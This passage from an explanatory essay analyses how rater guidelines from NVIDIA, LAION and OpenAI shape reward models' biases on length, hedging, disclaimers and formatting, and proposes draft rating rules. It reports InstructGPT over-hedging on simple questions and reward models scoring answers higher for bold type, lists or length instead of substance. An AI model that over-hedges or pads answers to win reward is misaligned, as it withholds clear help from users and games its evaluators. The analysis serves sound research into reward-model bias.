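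In 2025, Wang and colleagues gave length no direct weight in most cases, because "there can exist both succinct and verbose good responses". Instead, they counted padding against clarity and omissions against completeness. Irrelevant material, repetition and missing information each have their own checkbox, and the rating scales show how much to deduct. An answer with a small amount of repetition or irrelevant content can still score 4 for coherence, but blatant repetition or a lot of irrelevant content lowers the score to 3. Missing a small amount of information lowers a perfect correctness score to 4.

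This is the most precise of the published rules, because the rater has to identify what is wrong with the length. A long answer's length is not a fault if the rater can find nothing irrelevant or repeated in it. The rule also makes raters' work easier to check, since a reviewer can look for the repetition a rater reports.

Leaving out a necessary detail counts against an answer more than repeating one does. Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg. One answer gives the method in two sentences but leaves out cooling the egg afterwards. Another includes the cooling but gives the boiling time three times. If a rater considers these faults equally serious, the longer answer should be rated higher, because completeness ranks above clarity in the order of priorities. Comparing the answers can strengthen this effect, because the longer one shows the rater what the shorter one lacks, even if a reader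 of the shorter one alone would not have missed it. The guidelines limit this by deducting only for missing "necessary" details, so a rater has to judge what is necessary from the prompt and not from the other answer.

A rater may also deduct for the same repeated sentence twice, once under coherence and again under overall helpfulness, because the top helpfulness rating goes to an answer that is to the point "without any unnecessary information". Since helpfulness is supposed to drive the choice, this could offset some of the advantage that longer answers get from the order of priorities. The size of the effect depends on how each rater arrives at the helpfulness score.

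The guidelines also contain two inconsistent tie-break rules. In the list of priorities, when two answers are tied on everything above length, "expressing a preference based on response length is acceptable", so a rater who likes long answers may choose the longer one. In the definition of "slightly better", raters who consider two answers tied "should slightly prefer the shorter one". The 2024 guidelines had only the second rule. The 2025 version kept it and added the first, more permissive one, so two careful raters could make opposite choices and both cite the guidelines.

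### Moderate and very large differences in length

Rules of this kind assume that raters lean towards longer answers. Wen and colleagues found that their 29 professional raters, all of whom had a bachelor's degree, tended to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate. When the difference was too large, they tended to choose the shorter one. The researchers describe these preferences as "not very pronounced".

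Raters' preferences for longer and shorter answers can cancel out in an average. For prompts from public datasets, the answers raters chose averaged 437.5 characters and those they rejected averaged 454. For prompts from real users, the averages were 437 and 446. In a third set of human comparisons, collected for training, the chosen answers were slightly longer, at 440 characters against 433. A developer who looked only at these averages would conclude that raters had almost no preference about length, and would miss the range in which they favored the longer answer. The answers GPT-4o chose for the same project were about 16% longer than those it rejected.

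The finding doesn't show that raters were biased. A somewhat longer answer may well contain something useful, and one several times longer may be padded. Wen and colleagues did not compare answers of equal quality, so their result doesn't separate the value of what the extra words added from any preference for length itself.

If the raters were reacting to the size of the difference in length, no reward model that gives each answer a single score could reproduce their choices. For example, raters comparing equally good answers might prefer 200 words to 100 and 300 words to 200, but find 300 words excessive next to 100 and choose the shorter answer. To match the first two choices, the score must rise from 100 to 200 words and again from 200 to 300, so the 300-word answer must score higher than the 100-word answer, which contradicts the third choice. When comparisons form a loop like this,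 Wen and colleagues treat the answers in it as equally good. If the raters were instead reacting to answers that were too long for the prompt, a score that rises with length and then falls would fit their choices.

A tie-break rule favoring the shorter answer would matter most when the answers differ moderately in length, because raters already tend to choose the shorter answer when the difference is very large. Wen and colleagues had less need for such a rule because they let raters mark two answers as equally good. NVIDIA's raters had no such option, so some of their choices could depend on length alone.

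### What a tie-break rule does to the data

The effect of a tie-break rule depends on how many pairs are tied and how raters would otherwise have chosen. The share of all pairs that the longer answer wins is

share = (1 − t) × w + t × (1 − a) × s

where t is the share of pairs tied on substance, w is how often the longer answer wins the other pairs, s is how often it wins ties when raters follow their own taste, and a is the share of ties in which they apply the rule and choose the shorter answer.

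In an invented example, 30% of pairs are tied, and the longer answer wins 65% of ties and 58% of other pairs. Without a rule, it wins 0.7 × 58% + 0.3 × 65% = 60.1% of all pairs. If raters apply the rule to every tie, the longer answer wins none of them, and its share falls to 0.7 × 58% = 40.6%. The table also shows other ways of handling ties, and the reward gap that fits each result if the reward model responds only to length.

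| Treatment of tied pairs | Longer answer wins | Reward gap for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters follow their own taste | 60.1% | +0.41 |
| Raters mark them as ties and the developer discards them | 58.0% | +0.32 |
| Raters choose each answer equally often | 55.6% | +0.22 |
| Raters apply the shorter-answer rule to half of them and follow their own taste in the rest | 50.4% | +0.01 |
| Raters apply the shorter-answer rule to all of them | 40.6% | −0.38 |

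Discarding ties changes little, since the longer answer still wins most of the remaining pairs. Applying the rule to every tie nearly reverses the original preference. Under the assumptions of the earlier examples, with β at 0.1, training on the 60.1% data would make the assistant give the longer answer 98% of the time, and training on the 40.6% data would make it give the shorter answer just as often. NVIDIA's two tie-break instructions of 2025 could therefore lead to results as far apart as the top and bottom rows.

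### Whether 40.6% is too low

Longer answers should win 50% of pairs only if they are no better than shorter ones on average. At 50%, length no longer predicts the winner, and in the example raters would reach that rate by applying the rule to about 52% of ties. If the longer answer wins 58% of the untied pairs because it really is better in those pairs, then fair choices with ties split evenly would give 55.6%, which raters could reach by applying the rule to only 23% of ties.

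On the same assumption, the 40.6% data contains no wrong choices. The longer answer wins every pair in which it is better, and the shorter one wins the ties, as the developer intended. This could still overcorrect, depending on whether the reward model can recognize the better answer. If it can, it would learn to prefer brevity only when quality is equal. If it can't, length would be the easiest pattern for it to learn, as Singhal and colleagues suggested is often the case for reward models. Because the shorter answer wins 59% of the time, the model would then favor shorter answers everywhere, including in pairs where the extra length was useful.

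The 58% may itself include some bias. If the longer answer is really better in only half of the untied pairs, raters wrongly favored it in 8% of them, or 5.6 of every 100 pairs overall. A rule for ties can bring the longer answer's overall share down to 50%, but it leaves those 5.6 wrong choices in the data. The overall share would look balanced because errors in the tied pairs had offset errors in the untied pairs.

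A larger risk is that raters will call too many pairs ties. Comparing two long answers is tiring, and if ties go to the shorter answer, a rater can avoid the work by calling the answers equal and choosing the shorter one. If the longer answer would otherwise have won 58% of the pairs wrongly called ties, each additional 10% of all pairs wrongly called ties lowers its overall win rate by 5.8 percentage points. If raters called 45% of pairs ties instead of 30%, the longer answer would win only 31.9% of pairs. Some of the added losses would be pairs in which the longer answer contained something the user needed, so the assistant would learn to leave such things out.

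Published data make it hard to tell how common real ties are. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 data, raters judged one answer "slightly better" in a third of pairs, and the 22% of pairs dropped from training showed no overall preference. A true tie could be in either group. Even when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This may reflect a shared taste, or a real difference that the five-point scale was too coarse to record. A tie rate of 30% is plausible, but a developer would have to measure it, for example by letting raters mark ties in a sample of pairs.

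NVIDIA's weighting by strength would weaken the rule's effect, since tied pairs carry the lowest weight, 1. If raters labeled every other pair in the example "better", with a weight of 2, the longer answer would get 0.7 × 0.58 × 2 = 0.812 of a total weight of 1.7, or 47.8%, even with the rule applied to every tie. That is much closer to even than the unweighted 40.6%, although the raters' instructions are the same.

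Inconsistent use of the rule can also leave the developer paying for comparisons it can't use. Suppose three raters judge each tied pair, and each applies the rule half the time and otherwise prefers the longer answer 65% of the time. Each would choose the shorter answer 67.5% of the time. All three would agree on the shorter answer in about 31% of ties and on the longer answer in about 3%. Under NVIDIA's averaging, the remaining 66% would round to no preference and drop out of training, so the rule would have a much smaller effect than you would expect from the individual choices.

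A developer could keep the rule and reduce the false ties by having raters first name anything in the longer answer that the user would miss if it were cut. Raters would call the pair a tie only if they found nothing. NVIDIA already asks raters to justify each choice in a sentence or two, so this would add little work, and a reviewer could check the result against the two answers.

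## Wording on hedging and disclaimers

Caveats make an answer longer, but raters can't treat them all as padding, because a caveat is sometimes the most useful sentence in the answer. Raters have to distinguish hedging that reflects real uncertainty from habitual hedging, and warnings the reader needs from stock disclaimers.

In one of NVIDIA's worked examples from 2024, the user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. Wang and colleagues reject both sample answers, 8 p.m. and 10 p.m. The right answer depends on the date, which the prompt doesn't give. It is 4 a.m. the next day while San Francisco is on daylight saving time and 5 a.m. otherwise. Hedging by giving both times and explaining when each applies would improve an answer. "Probably 8 p.m., but I'm not certain" is also a hedge, but it gives the user a wrong time and doesn't explain what is uncertain.

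A warning is more useful when it is specific to the question. "Check that your cold remedy doesn't already contain paracetamol" gives someone with a headache a reason to check the packet. "Always consult a professional before taking any medicine" could appear in an answer about any medicine, so it adds nothing about paracetamol.

### OpenAI's explanation for a model that over-hedged

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that their largest InstructGPT model could "overly hedge". When asked a simple question, it sometimes replied that there was no one answer and listed several, even when the context made one fairly clear. The researchers suspected that this happened partly because they had told raters to "reward epistemic humility", meaning to give credit for admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may then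 have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

The researchers suspected this but didn't test it. A test would have needed comparisons from raters who worked without the instruction, and a second model trained on those comparisons. The researchers noticed the fault while using the model and gave examples, but didn't measure how often it occurred.

The excerpt of the rater instructions that OpenAI published comes from the final evaluations and doesn't mention humility. Its one example about doubt discourages hedging. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the false premise rather than say "It's not totally clear". OpenAI revised the instructions during the project, so the raters whose choices trained the model may have worked from different wording.

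The suspected mechanism is plausible even if the raters used good judgement. Suppose that a reward model can detect hedged wording but can't tell which questions have settled answers. The share of comparisons that the hedged answer wins is

share = u × a + (1 − u) × b

where u is the share of prompts with no settled answer, a is how often the hedged answer wins on those prompts, and b is how often it wins on the rest. In an invented example, a is 90% and b is 40%. The table shows what happens as the mix of prompts changes, under the assumptions of the earlier examples.

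| Prompts with no settled answer | Comparisons the hedged answer wins | Hedged answers after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 12% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 98% |

The raters behave identically in every row. The assistant hedges on nearly everything when the data contain many open questions, including questions as simple as those on which InstructGPT over-hedged, but it seldom hedges, even when it should, if the data contain few. Ouyang and colleagues thought that adversarial data collection, which means deliberately gathering prompts on which the model fails, could greatly reduce over-hedging. In this example, it would add settled questions on which raters prefer unhedged answers. It would work best if these questions also helped the reward model learn which questions are settled.

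### What guidelines tell raters about doubt

In NVIDIA's 2024 guidelines, Wang and colleagues told raters to prefer the answer that "expresses uncertainty" when a question "cannot be answered definitively". Raters were also to prefer an answer that pushed back on a false premise, so expressing uncertainty earned no credit when the premise needed correcting. If they were unsure whether an answer was correct, they were to search the internet, which gave them a way to find out whether a question had a definitive answer.

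Both rules fall under correctness, and raters can't choose "slightly better" when two answers differ in correctness. If only one answer includes a necessary hedge, the rater must therefore choose "better" or "much better", which have weights of 2 and 3 in training. A needless hedge is usually a minor fault of clarity, with a weight of 1. If raters rewarded necessary hedges as often as they penalized needless ones, hedged answers would still receive at least two thirds of the total weight.

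Another rule in the same guidelines works against hedging. Raters mark both answers invalid if neither is correct, and NVIDIA excludes those judgments. But a hedge is most valuable when an answer is wrong, because it prompts the user to check. If the time is wrong, NVIDIA would exclude a comparison between "It's 8 p.m." and "I think it's 8 p.m., but check whether the clocks have changed." Comparisons between hedged and unhedged correct answers would stay in the data, and raters would probably favor the unhedged ones. In 2025, Wang and colleagues still let raters mark both answers invalid, but only when both score 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness.

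LAION gave OpenAssistant volunteers the simpler rule of ranking a reply that admits to not knowing below a correct reply and above an incorrect one. This rewards a model for declining to guess when it is likely to be wrong. If its answers to some kind of question are right with probability p, an answer beats an admission of ignorance in a fraction p of comparisons. When every comparison counts equally, answering is the better policy if p exceeds 50%. For questions about drug doses, a developer might consider a wrong answer three times as bad as a missed right one. Giving the comparisons with wrong answers triple weight would raise the break-even point to 75%.

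LAION's ranking has no category for a partly confident answer. "It's probably Port Vila" counts as correct if Port Vila is the capital and incorrect if it isn't, so volunteers who follow the ranking give no credit for the "probably". But LAION also told reply writers to let users know when information is unverified, and volunteers judge replies by how well they follow the guidelines as a whole, so some may have given credit for such a warning anyway.

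### What they tell raters about warnings

LAION told its volunteers to penalize replies that "fail to provide adequate warnings or caveats". Its instructions for writing replies add requirements for high-risk topics such as medicine, law and chemistry. A reply should explain the potential dangers. It should also tell the user that the assistant is a language model that can be wrong, and that nobody should act on the reply without a professional's opinion. Only the explanation of dangers varies with the question.

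No LAION rule makes an unnecessary warning a fault in itself. LAION told writers not to dodge questions, which rules out replies that contain only disclaimers. But a reply can answer the question and then add two stock sentences of warning without breaking any rule, because the rule on superfluous details is too narrow to cover them.

NVIDIA's 2024 guidelines have no rule requiring warnings. A rater can mark down an answer as incomplete if it leaves out an important danger, or for irrelevant information if it ends with a stock disclaimer. The rater decides whether a particular caution is necessary or irrelevant.

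OpenAI's published rules for its models also give some kinds of caution more authority than others. The commentator thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in the February 2025 version with their levels of authority. "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, like the rules on tone and style. "Provide information without giving regulated advice" is at developer level, so a business building on the model can lift it but an ordinary user can't. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions as ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors.

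OpenAI has also treated needless caution as a defect. In March 2026, it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and credited user feedback for the change. Users had evidently complained that some answers sounded too cautious and others too sure. In August 2026, the company added a section to the *Model Spec* called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". An October 2026 notice, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists honesty and transparency among five values that now organize the *Model Spec*. The same revision removed most of its detailed style guidance.

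### Raters' dislike of uncertain wording

Evidence from preference data suggests that raters more often reward too little hedging, although the InstructGPT researchers worried that they would reward too much. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets that developers had used to train an open-source reward model: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, its summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise". The researchers searched the texts for phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm sure", or uncertainty, such as "I think" or "perhaps".

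Uncertain phrases appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so an answer that contained one won about 47% of the time. In direct pairings, raters chose texts with uncertain phrases 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with confident phrases. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with confident phrases. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favor of expressed certainty.

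Under the assumptions of the earlier examples, an assistant trained at β = 0.1 with that 47% win rate would leave out the hedge about 76% of the time.

Raters may have disliked the hedged answers because those answers were worse. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases without comparing answers of equal accuracy, so the datasets can't show whether the raters were wrong to dislike them. In another part of the study, models' answers with uncertain phrases were right 32% of the time, and those with confident phrases 53%. Raters who knew the facts would have rejected hedged answers more often even if the wording didn't matter to them. The four datasets also came from projects with different instructions, so the figures don't show how raters behave without guidance.

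The researchers' test of the reward model avoids the problem of accuracy. They paired questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with phrases such as "I think it's" and compared the scores. Plain statements averaged 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and uncertain phrases −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point lead of plain statements over uncertain phrases corresponds to a preference of more than 99%, far stronger than anything in the human data. The test used short fragments, unlike the full answers people usually judge, so the exact size of the gap may not carry over.

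Zhou and colleagues also found that base models used more uncertain phrases than confident ones, while models trained with human feedback used more confident ones. These included text-davinci-003, from the same company as InstructGPT. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in answers to multiple-choice exam questions, mostly after asking the models to state how certain they were. A model could favor confident phrases there and still give several answers to easy questions, as Ouyang and colleagues described.

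### What a hedge is worth to the reader

Zhou and colleagues tested how hedging affects users with a trivia game about obscure capital cities. Participants saw the beginning of an assistant's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it was a confident phrase or a plain statement, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it expressed uncertainty. A guideline that removes hedges therefore makes answers sound as certain as explicit statements of certainty.

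In a longer version of the game, participants played 50 rounds and learned after each whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Half the answers were wrong, so participants who always relied on them or always looked them up would score zero. An assistant that hedged every answer or none would not have helped participants do better.

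| Assistant's wording | Good decisions while the wording was misleading | Good decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Matched its accuracy throughout | not applicable | 97% across all rounds |
| Five wrong answers worded confidently | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers worded uncertainly | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedging did more damage at first, but participants recovered completely once the wording became reliable. They did not fully recover from false confidence, even though the misleading answers appeared only in the first 20 rounds. They also began to trust some of the hedged answers, all of which were wrong. A developer who has to accept some mistakes in one direction might therefore prefer needless hedges. But the game had only 25 participants in each condition, all from the US, and the needless hedges stopped after 20 rounds. Users of a model that keeps hedging by habit may never learn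 which hedges matter.

### One medication question, three answers

Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together for a headache?" Most adults can, and this is well established. The table gives three invented answers.

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Vague | It may be possible, but everyone is different. I am an AI and can make mistakes, so please ask a doctor before taking any medicine. |
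| Bare | Yes, you can take them together. |
| Specific | Yes, most adults can take both at the doses on the packet. Ask a pharmacist first if you have had a stomach ulcer or take a blood thinner, because ibuprofen can cause bleeding. Check that nothing else you are taking contains paracetamol. |

Under LAION's guidelines, the specific answer ranks first because it is correct and explains the dangers. The bare answer is correct but omits the warnings that medical questions need. The vague answer includes the required lines about language models and professionals but doesn't answer the question. Since LAION puts accuracy and helpfulness first, the bare answer should rank second, ahead of the vague one.

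NVIDIA's 2024 guidelines lead to the same ranking for different reasons. The vague answer fails on instruction following because it doesn't answer the user's question about whether they could take the two. The bare answer follows the instruction but is less correct than the specific one because it is incomplete.

The order of the bottom two answers is debatable in both rankings. The bare answer could hurt someone with an ulcer, while the vague one at least sends that person to a doctor. InstructGPT's final instructions could reverse the two, because they name medical advice as a high-stakes domain and put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. A rater using NVIDIA's guidelines could also decide that the question has no definitive answer because "everyone is different", and then prefer the vague answer for expressing uncertainty. NVIDIA's rule depends on the rater knowing that the general answer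 is settled.

The two guidelines disagree when raters compare two versions of the specific answer, one of which ends with "I am a language model and can be wrong, so do not act on this without a professional's opinion." LAION's volunteers should prefer the version with that sentence, because LAION asked for it. NVIDIA's raters should prefer the version without it, either because the sentence is unnecessary or because ties go to the shorter answer. A stock disclaimer gains or loses reward in comparisons like this one, between two good answers, because larger faults decide the other comparisons.

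If the user instead asks about taking ibuprofen with "my blood pressure tablets", the answer depends on which tablets they are. A response that explains this and asks for the name should score higher than a confident yes. "It may be possible, but everyone is different" is still a poor response because it doesn't tell the user what to find out.

### A draft rule

The following wording tries to keep the cautions that help a reader and to remove the reward for the others.

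1. Before judging any expression of doubt, find out whether the question has a settled answer. Search if you are unsure.
2. If good sources disagree, or the answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, prefer the response that explains what the doubt is about. "It depends" earns credit only if the response names what it depends on.
3. If the answer is settled and both responses give it correctly, count doubt about it as a minor error of correctness.
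4. If both responses are wrong, prefer the one that signals doubt. Do not discard the pair.
5. Rank a response that admits to not knowing below a correct one and above a wrong one.
6. Credit a warning if it names a specific risk and could change what this user does. Treat a response that omits such a warning as incomplete.
7. If a warning would fit under any answer on the same topic, give it no credit. If the responses are otherwise equal, prefer the one without it.

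The third rule moves needless doubt from clarity to correctness, so it ranks equally with missing doubt. OpenAI's Hillary Clinton example, listed under truthfulness, is a precedent. A reader who is told that a settled matter is unclear has learned something false. The change also removes the difference in weight that favors hedged answers under NVIDIA's scheme, if raters penalize both faults with similar strength.

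Under the third rule, a hedged answer loses to an otherwise identical plain one when both are right, and under the fourth, it wins when both are wrong. Without the fourth rule, the third would teach the model to sound sure of everything. If a model is right 70% of the time on a type of question, hedging would lose 70% of those comparisons, and if it is right 30% of the time, hedging would win 70%. The model therefore does best by hedging when its answer is more likely wrong than right. A developer who wants the model to hedge at higher levels of accuracy too can give more weight to the pairs in which both answers are wrong.

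These rules are hard to apply because raters must check facts before they can judge tone. A rater without medical training may not know whether a risk is real, and one with it may consider a warning too obvious to credit. Under the sixth rule, raters must therefore imagine a user who knows only what the prompt suggests. NVIDIA's 2025 instructions for written justifications tell raters to avoid statements such as "I think that...". This would hide some of these difficulties, because a rater who was guessing would write the same kind of sentence as one who was sure that a question was settled. If raters could mark "I could not tell whether this is settled", the developer could send the pair to an expert.

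The law or the developer requires some disclaimers. The seventh rule would teach the model to drop these, so the developer should write the requirement into the prompt. Raters would then judge the disclaimer as part of following instructions, as they do when a user asks for a table.

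## Wording on formatting and politeness

A rater needs to know whether a question has a settled answer to judge a hedge, but not to judge layout or friendliness. A rater can see a bulleted list or a cheerful first line before reading the rest of an answer, and may judge the rest more favorably as a result. Guidelines don't need to draw attention to these features, but they do need to specify how much credit to give them.

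### Three rules on formatting

LAION told the volunteers who wrote OpenAssistant replies to break up longer ones with paragraphs and line breaks, and to use markdown for lists, tables and code. It told the volunteers who ranked replies to penalize any that were hard to read because of "a lack of formatting, capitalization or other errors". This wording mainly covers missing formatting. A three-sentence reply chopped into headings and bold fragments can also be harder to read than one plain paragraph, but a volunteer would have to stretch "other errors" to penalize it.

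NVIDIA's 2024 rule has no such test. Wang and colleagues wrote: "When no specific formatting is requested responses with better formatting are preferred." They said formatting covers anything appropriate to the response, such as splitting a travel itinerary by day or adding a table nobody asked for "when it makes sense", and they set no other limit. The same guidelines include a penalty for needless length but none for needless formatting.

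Their worked example for "slightly better" applies the rule to two answers to a prompt that asks for a description of photosynthesis and how light intensity affects it. One answer numbers the two stages of the process and puts the effects of low and high light in bullet points. The other covers the same topics in three short paragraphs. Both are correct, and the first wins for its "style and formatting" and its extra facts. It is also about twice as long. Neither a rater studying this example nor a reward model trained on such pairs can determine whether the bullet points would have won without the extra facts.

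In 2025, Wang and colleagues made formatting part of clarity. Raters should generally prefer answers that are "more readable due to their formatting", through appropriate use of "paragraphs, lists, tables, etc." Since that list includes paragraphs, plain prose can count as good formatting. Raters also got a checkbox for formatting problems, which can record too much formatting as well as too little. A correct answer can now be rated "better" than another correct one for its layout only if it is "significantly" better formatted, a word missing from the 2024 version. NVIDIA also barred raters from using lists in their own written justifications.

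### Why "better" turns into "more"

A rater who looks for better formatting will usually find it in an answer with headings and bullets rather than one in paragraphs. Judging whether the bullets were a good idea takes longer, because the rater has to read both answers and imagine the bulleted one without them. The wording also sets no limit on formatting, so an answer that wins one comparison because it has bullets can lose the next to an answer with bullets and headings.

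A reward model can add these small steps together. Suppose that raters choose the more formatted of two equally good answers 55% of the time, whether they are comparing a few bullets with none or headings and bullets with bullets alone. Each step then adds 0.20 to the score. Five steps add 1.0, nearly half the 2.2 gap between correct and wrong answers in the earlier example. The raters may never have compared two answers five steps apart, and if they had, they might have hated the more formatted one.

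In principle, the 2025 wording interrupts this. Readability doesn't keep rising with each added heading, so a rater who follows the wording has a reason to reject the fifth step. But a rater who likes bullet points will sincerely find them readable.

### What the rater's screen shows

Markdown appears as formatting only in software that renders it. A tool that renders `**Dose:** 200 mg` shows the first word in bold, while a tool that doesn't shows the asterisks. The difference is largest for tables. A rendered table is often the easiest way to compare several items, but a raw one is a block of vertical bars and hyphens with the contents scattered between them.

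Two raters with the same guidelines but different tools could therefore make opposite choices, each correct for what was on their screen. NVIDIA's 2024 guidelines address this by saying that the vendor's tool should render markdown, including tables, lists and shell scripts. The published 2025 guidelines mention markdown but don't repeat the instruction. A tool might also render markdown but not LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, and would then show a formatted list of steps with `\frac{60}{\tan(22^\circ)}` in the middle.

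The reward model receives a response as raw characters, even when raters see it rendered. If raters favored neatly rendered tables, the reward model learns to reward the vertical bars and hyphens that produce them, and the assistant learns to write them. This works in a chat window that renders markdown, but it works badly for a business that uses the same model to write text messages, because its customers see the raw symbols. The guidelines should therefore tell raters where the answer will appear. A developer who serves both kinds of display could put that information in the prompt, so that raters reward tables where they render and plain sentences where they don't, and the assistant can learn when to use each.

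### Formats that win comparisons

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on formatting. It first compares preferred and rejected answers in four sets of preference data, only one of which came entirely from people. That set holds about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The paper reports that these voters tended to prefer answers with bold type and lists, and that GPT-4, which labeled two of the other sets, generally did so more strongly. GPT-4 also favored emoji and links. The results show no such preference among people, although the abstract groups them with the models on this point.

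These comparisons don't show that Arena visitors preferred answers because of their formatting. The preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, and they may have been better.

A second test avoided that problem. For each kind of formatting, the researchers took 200 answers that contained it, made a copy of each with the formatting removed, and had seven automatic judges compare the two versions. A judge that ignores formatting should choose the formatted version about half the time. The table shows how often each judge chose the formatted version, with ties counted as half a win.

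| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked to compare answers | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic, trained to write judgements | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise model, trained to compare two answers | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias, FsfairX retrained to remove other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
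| ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Zephyr, a score taken from a trained assistant | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

With 200 pairs, a result within about seven points of 50% could be due to chance. Six of the seven judges preferred bold type, usually by a wide margin. Emoji divided them, with three clearly in favor and three clearly against. The list column shows that formatting preferences can persist through retraining. OffsetBias is FsfairX retrained on data meant to remove several known biases, none of them about formatting, and the preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%.

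Formatting could also outweigh content. GPT-4 compared two correct answers to a trigonometry question about the length of a shadow and preferred the slightly more rigorous one. After the researchers bolded some words in the losing answer, GPT-4 preferred it to both originals. In another of their examples, the prompt asks for a news category, and "Arts & Culture" in bold beat the same words without it, even though bold can't guide the reader's eye when it covers the whole answer.

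The test with matched pairs had no human participants, so it can't show how much human raters care about bold type when nothing else differs. It does show how such a preference in the training data affects reward models. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold type or lists from a training set, then added a few pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one.

| Added pairs, as a share of the training data | Reward model chooses the list |
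|---|---|
| none | 51% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. For bold type, the same share raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

Under NVIDIA's 2024 wording, "better formatting" decides the choice when two answers are equal on everything ranked higher, and those are the pairs that most resemble the ones Zhang and colleagues added. In NVIDIA's training set of 6,766 pairs, 0.70% is 47 pairs. Real pairs are much less clean, since two models seldom write the same answer in different layouts, and raters disagree. But a rule that pushes a few dozen close decisions in the same direction may be enough to matter.

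Training the assistant then strengthened the preference, as it did for length. Assistants trained on the biased reward models used more lists and bold type than before, as did one trained on the reward model from the cleaned data. The effect was stronger when the assistant kept writing new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from a single fixed batch.

UltraFeedback showed weaker format preferences than the other three datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4 first scored each answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average decided which answer won. This explanation is unproven, since the dataset also used different prompts and answers, but it supports having raters score the substance before they choose, as NVIDIA did in 2025.

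### Rankings with the style taken out

LMSYS, which runs Chatbot Arena, was also concerned that style was affecting its leaderboard. *Does style matter?* (2024) examines why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude ranked lower than people's experience with it suggested. The ranking changed when the team controlled for answer length and markdown, and they concluded that style strongly affects where models place.

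One way to control for style is to add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + g × (x(A) − x(B)))

Here s is each model's underlying strength, x is the amount of some style feature in its answer, such as the number of list items, and g is how much each extra item sways voters. The analyst estimates s and g together from many votes. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, always uses five more list items, and g is 0.05. The total gap is 0.41, and the list items account for 0.25 of it. With the remaining 0.16, A would win about 54% of votes if both models used the same number of items.

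Zhang and colleagues did something similar with eight models, ranking them first with an ordinary reward model and then with one trained not to respond to bold type and lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, while all the Llama models fell, including Llama 3 70B, which went from second to fifth. The judges were reward models, but Claude moved in the direction that LMSYS's question about it would suggest.

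A ranking that controls for formatting measures something narrower than it seems to. If a model uses a table where a table helps, the formula may credit the win to the table instead of the model. A reader who wants to know which model answers better would want the model to keep part of that credit. The method can't distinguish useful tables from decorative ones because it only counts them.

Style control is still in use. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a discussion on the AI-hosting site Hugging Face, andreferretti pointed out that Gemini Flash 3.5 was in Arena's top ten but missing from Arena's style-controlled data. A maintainer added the model by hand and promised to look into the automatic updates. Scale AI, which supplied many of NVIDIA's raters, also lists style control among the ranking methods in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

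### A formatting rule

This draft tries to keep the credit for layout that helps and remove it for the rest.

> Judge the layout as the user will see it. If the prompt asks for a format, treat that as an instruction. Otherwise, imagine each answer as plain paragraphs with the same words, and credit the layout only if that version would lose something, such as the order of steps, a comparison across columns, or code that the user can copy. Treat other headings, bullets, bold type and emoji as neutral, or as a clarity problem if they make the answer harder to follow. If two answers differ only in layout, choose "slightly better" at most.

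To follow the third sentence, raters must do mentally what Zhang and colleagues did to their test answers. Bold type on "Arts & Culture" fails because removing it loses nothing. An itinerary split by day passes. The photosynthesis answer passes for its numbered stages, which happen in order, and perhaps for its bullets contrasting low and high light. It would still win, but the rater would have to explain why.

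The draft treats useless formatting as neutral. Telling raters to choose the plainer answer in a tie would do more to offset the preference for bold type, but the results with added pairs are a reason for caution. If a few hundred consistent choices can teach a reward model to favor lists, they can presumably also teach it to penalize them, including the helpful ones. A developer whose model already puts headings on everything might accept that risk for a while.

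Raters still have to judge how much a layout helps, which varies by reader. Removing bullets hurts someone who skims on a phone more than someone who reads every word. The rule also doesn't specify when an answer is long enough to need headings. A fixed word count would be easier to check, but it would be wrong for recipes, which need structure at any length. Raters could disagree on both points and still agree that the bold category label should not raise a score, which would remove the easiest way to be rewarded for decoration.

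### What guidelines say about politeness

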